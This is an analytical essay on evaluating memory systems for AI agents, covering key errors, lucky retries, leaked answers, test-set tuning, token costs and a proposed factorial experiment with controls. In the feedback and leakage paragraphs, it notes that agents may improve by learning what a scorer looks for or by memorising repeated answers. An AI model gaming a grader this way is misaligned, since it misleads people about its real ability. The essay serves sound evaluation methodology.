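Take an invented case in which a rule store solves 95% of orders when the key is right and 25% when it is wrong, while verbal memory solves 80%. If a share ρ of the keys is wrong, the rule store solves

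95(1 − ρ) + 25ρ = 95 − 70ρ percent

The rule store does worse than verbal memory once more than about 21% of the keys are wrong. With five codes per order, a program that reads each code correctly 95% of the time will still get at least one wrong in about 23% of orders, assuming independent errors. An experiment that supplied perfect keys would have shown the rule store ahead by 15 points.

*TEPA* (2026), a study of outdated memories, includes a test of this kind. The tasks stay the same, but the memory system receives a corrupted key with a chosen probability. Varying that probability shows how accurate the keys must be for a structured memory to be worth having.

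### Scores that say little about memory

Some results are true by construction, such as PRECEPT's zero partial matches and zero repeats, and the near-zero rate of rule violations under MetaAct's guards. They show that the software works as designed, but not that the agent completes more tasks.

Retries can hide a poor memory. In Shahmansoori's logistics tests, an agent had five attempts to find the right one of four ports. An agent that guessed at random each time, with no memory at all, would succeed with probability

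1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76%

On these tasks, an agent that never tried the same port twice would always succeed by the fourth attempt, even without lessons from earlier tasks. Reflexion eventually solved 80.0% of them, so its final score is almost no evidence that its lessons helped. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robots that revise their own programs, cites another 2026 study that attributed a substantial part of agents' apparent self-improvement to lucky draws.

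Correct answers can also leak into the memory through feedback. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional financial work, a separate agent scores each piece of work against a rubric and returns specific diagnoses, which the tested agent turns into memories or skills. The benchmark compares this agent with one whose memory is wiped before every task. But this comparison cannot show whether an agent improved by learning to do the work better or by learning what the scorer looks for.

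Leaked answers may favour a rule store, because a table can return them word for word, while an agent with prose lessons still has to find and copy them. Leaks can also favour prose memory. *SEA-Eval* (2026) describes an agent, OpenClaw, that may have memorised the answers to tasks it repeated. It needed very few tokens for those tasks, but many more for similar ones after it had worked on something unrelated.

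*EvoWeave* (2026) has stricter rules. No agent attempts a task twice, no memory contains the benchmark's labels, and every method starts with an empty memory and receives the tasks in the same order. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) allows task types to recur but scores each program on inputs the agent has not seen.

Choosing the best configuration on the test tasks inflates its score. Jayaram and colleagues had used their development tasks to write lessons, so they compared configurations on the test tasks, including five for DeepSeek-V3.2. Noise in their setup gives a single run a standard deviation of about 4 tasks. If all five configurations were equally good, the best of them would still score about 4.7 tasks, or 2.8 points, above its true average. To guard against this, the researchers also reported results under a rule they had fixed beforehand, which was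 to use every guideline. DeepSeek's 9.5-point gain is the result under that rule. For gpt-oss-120b, the gain was 11.3 points under the fixed rule and 15.5 for the best configuration.

### Unequal costs and older models

With all its guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2 used 263,000 tokens per task, compared with 148,000 without memory. ACE used 634,000. The scaffold sends the guidelines to the model again at every step, so a long prose memory adds many tokens even if the agent rarely needs it. With gpt-oss-120b, IBM's selected guidelines tied with ACE while using about a seventh of the tokens. The researchers consider this the more useful result for a company choosing between the two.

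An agent without memory could spend the same extra tokens on checking its work or trying again. If it improved as much that way, the stored lessons would have added nothing. The tokens used to write the lessons should also be counted, and *FinEvo-Bench* adds the tokens an agent uses for reflection to those it uses for the task. Token counts don't include the work of the people who choose a rule store's codes and write the software that recognises them.

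Many direct comparisons used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini in the PRECEPT tests. Stronger models can remove the problem that a memory was meant to solve. In the original tests of ReasoningBank, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro with memory succeeded on 53.9% of 684 WebArena tasks. Ye and colleagues' agent, built on the newer GPT-5-mini, reached 55.3% without memory.

A smaller gain doesn't always mean that memory matters less, because a strong model may have few failures left to fix. On ALFWorld's 134 tasks, the full *RPMS* system raised the success rate by 23.9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it cut Sonnet's failures by 89%, from 18 to 2, and the 8B model's by only 37%, from 86 to 54. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had little room to improve on ALFWorld, solving 94% of the tasks without memory in the WikiTrace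 experiments.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

A fairer experiment would start with a set of lessons that people had verified. Each lesson would come in two versions with the same content, one a sentence and the other a set of labelled fields. It would also have a key and a guard against the action it rules out. The researchers could then make three choices independently:

| Factor | First option | Second option |
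|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A sentence | Labelled fields |
| How the scaffold finds the lesson | Similarity search | Exact key |
| What the lesson does | Advises the model | Advises it, and code enforces the guard |

In the shipping example, the sentence might be "If Rotterdam returns PORT-503, send express hazardous goods through Hamburg." The fields would list the port, the error code, the service, the cargo and the replacement. The guard would block another booking at Rotterdam for that kind of order. A lesson can have a key and a guard whether it is written as a sentence or as fields, so all eight combinations are possible, including a prose lesson with exact lookup and enforcement.

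The lesson should appear at the same moment in every condition. The MetaAct and *FIRE* experiments suggested that advice may work better just before the relevant action than at the start of the task. *Decision Context* adds that some rules depend on what a tool returns, so no scaffold can determine whether they apply until the result arrives. If enforced lessons appeared at the right time and advisory ones only at the start, the test could not separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of timing.

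Here are some invented results, as percentages of tasks solved on the first try:

| What the model reads | Search | Advice only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Similarity | 60 | 56 |
| Sentence | Exact key | 72 | 82 |
| Labelled fields | Similarity | 61 | 57 |
| Labelled fields | Exact key | 73 | 83 |

The full rule store's 83% is 23 points above the prose memory's 60%, but the format accounts for only 1 of those points. A typical comparison would include only those two cells of the table and would attribute the whole lead to structured rules. Exact lookup adds 12 points when the lessons are advisory. Enforcement adds 10 points with exact lookup but subtracts 4 with similarity search, presumably because the guard sometimes comes from a lesson that doesn't fit. Averaging those two effects would give +3 and hide the most useful finding, which is that enforcement helps only with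 exact lookup.

Testing all eight combinations uses runs efficiently, because every run contributes to the estimate for every factor. With 168 tasks, IBM's level of noise and five runs per combination, the estimate of each factor's average effect would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. For an interaction between two factors, such as the reversal above, it would be about 1.5 points. The runs would take 6,720 task attempts, not counting controls.

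The experiment needs two controls. An agent without memory shows whether the lessons help at all. An agent given the raw trajectories behind the lessons, with the same token budget, shows whether writing the lessons was worthwhile. The second control matters because condensed lessons can lack specifics, which Zhao and colleagues give as one reason agents ignore them. *Always-On Agents* also cites a benchmark on which putting recent history in the prompt beat several purpose-built memory systems.

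All conditions would then run on three versions of the tasks. In the first, orders use familiar wording and codes. In the second, the same situations appear in new words ("terminal suspended until further notice"), and software has to extract the key. In the third, some answers change without any visible sign, as when a different tool becomes the right one in *TEPA*. *TEPA* uses 50 random seeds with 160 tasks each, and a fixed program carries out the actions, so differences come from the memory rather than from a language model's sampling.

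Each remaining threat to a valid comparison has its own control:

| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| One system has better lessons | The same verified lessons in all eight conditions |
| Chance differences | At least five runs per condition |
| Different scaffolds | One scaffold for every condition |
| Silent software faults | Checks that the lessons reached the agent and the guards ran |
| A favourable stream of tasks | Related and unrelated tasks, in several random orders |
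| Perfect keys | Extracted keys, and deliberate errors at known rates |
| Scores true by construction | Task success, scored by code separate from the guards |
| Lucky retries | First-try success reported separately |
| Leaked answers | New cases and hidden tests |
| Tuning on the test | Separate tasks for choosing a configuration |
| Unequal cost | Equal token budgets, including the cost of writing lessons |
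| Outdated models | A current model, on tasks it often fails |

### Gains, regressions and repeats

Average success can hide a great deal. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory. With memory, it solves 10 of the 20 it had failed but fails 10 of the 80 it had solved. Its average is still 80%, although the memory changed a fifth of the results. Lee and colleagues, who built WikiTrace, therefore report two rates. They first run the agent without memory three times and take the majority result for each task:

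Gain = share of runs with memory that succeed, on tasks the agent usually failed without it

Regression = share of runs with memory that fail, on tasks the agent usually solved without it

In the example, Gain is 50% and Regression is 12.5%. Both need to be compared with repeat runs without memory, because some results change by chance, as the 9.7% failure rate in Lee and colleagues' reruns showed. WikiTrace's Gain was 35 points above the rerun level, while Gain was 27 points above it for the same lessons without links and 7 to 14 points above it for the older memory systems.

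The researchers should also count repeated mistakes, using a program that shares no code with the guards and applies one definition of "same mistake" to every condition. They should record separately whether the agent found the right lesson, because better lookup doesn't guarantee better results. When Jiang, Huang and colleagues enlarged a library from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were the intended one fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success stayed about the same because a related skill was often good enough.

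### Which result would support which claim

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A structured format helps | Fields beat sentences with the same search and the same enforcement | The gap disappears once those are equal |
| Exact lookup is better than similarity search | It solves more tasks even with keys extracted from new wording | It wins only with supplied keys |
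| Enforcement helps | It raises Gain or lowers Regression | It only lowers the number of rule violations |
| Prose carries over better to new cases | Sentences beat fields on reworded or related tasks, with the same search | Fields do equally well there |
| Rule stores adapt better to change | They make fewer errors in total after answers change | They recover faster but lose more at first |
| Writing lessons is worthwhile | The best lessons beat raw trajectories at equal cost | They beat only the agent without memory |

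The test of adaptation would also have to let each system update its lessons in its own way after the change, because a system with fixed lessons cannot recover. Researchers could give both systems the same starting lessons and the same feedback, then compare deletion by code with rewriting by a model.

Using verified lessons also skips the step where many agents go wrong, writing the lesson. A second experiment could give each system the same failed trajectories and let it write its own prose lessons or rules. People would check these lessons and rules for truth before any agent used them. If a rule store did better in that experiment but not in the first, its advantage would lie in producing truer lessons, not in how it stores or applies them.
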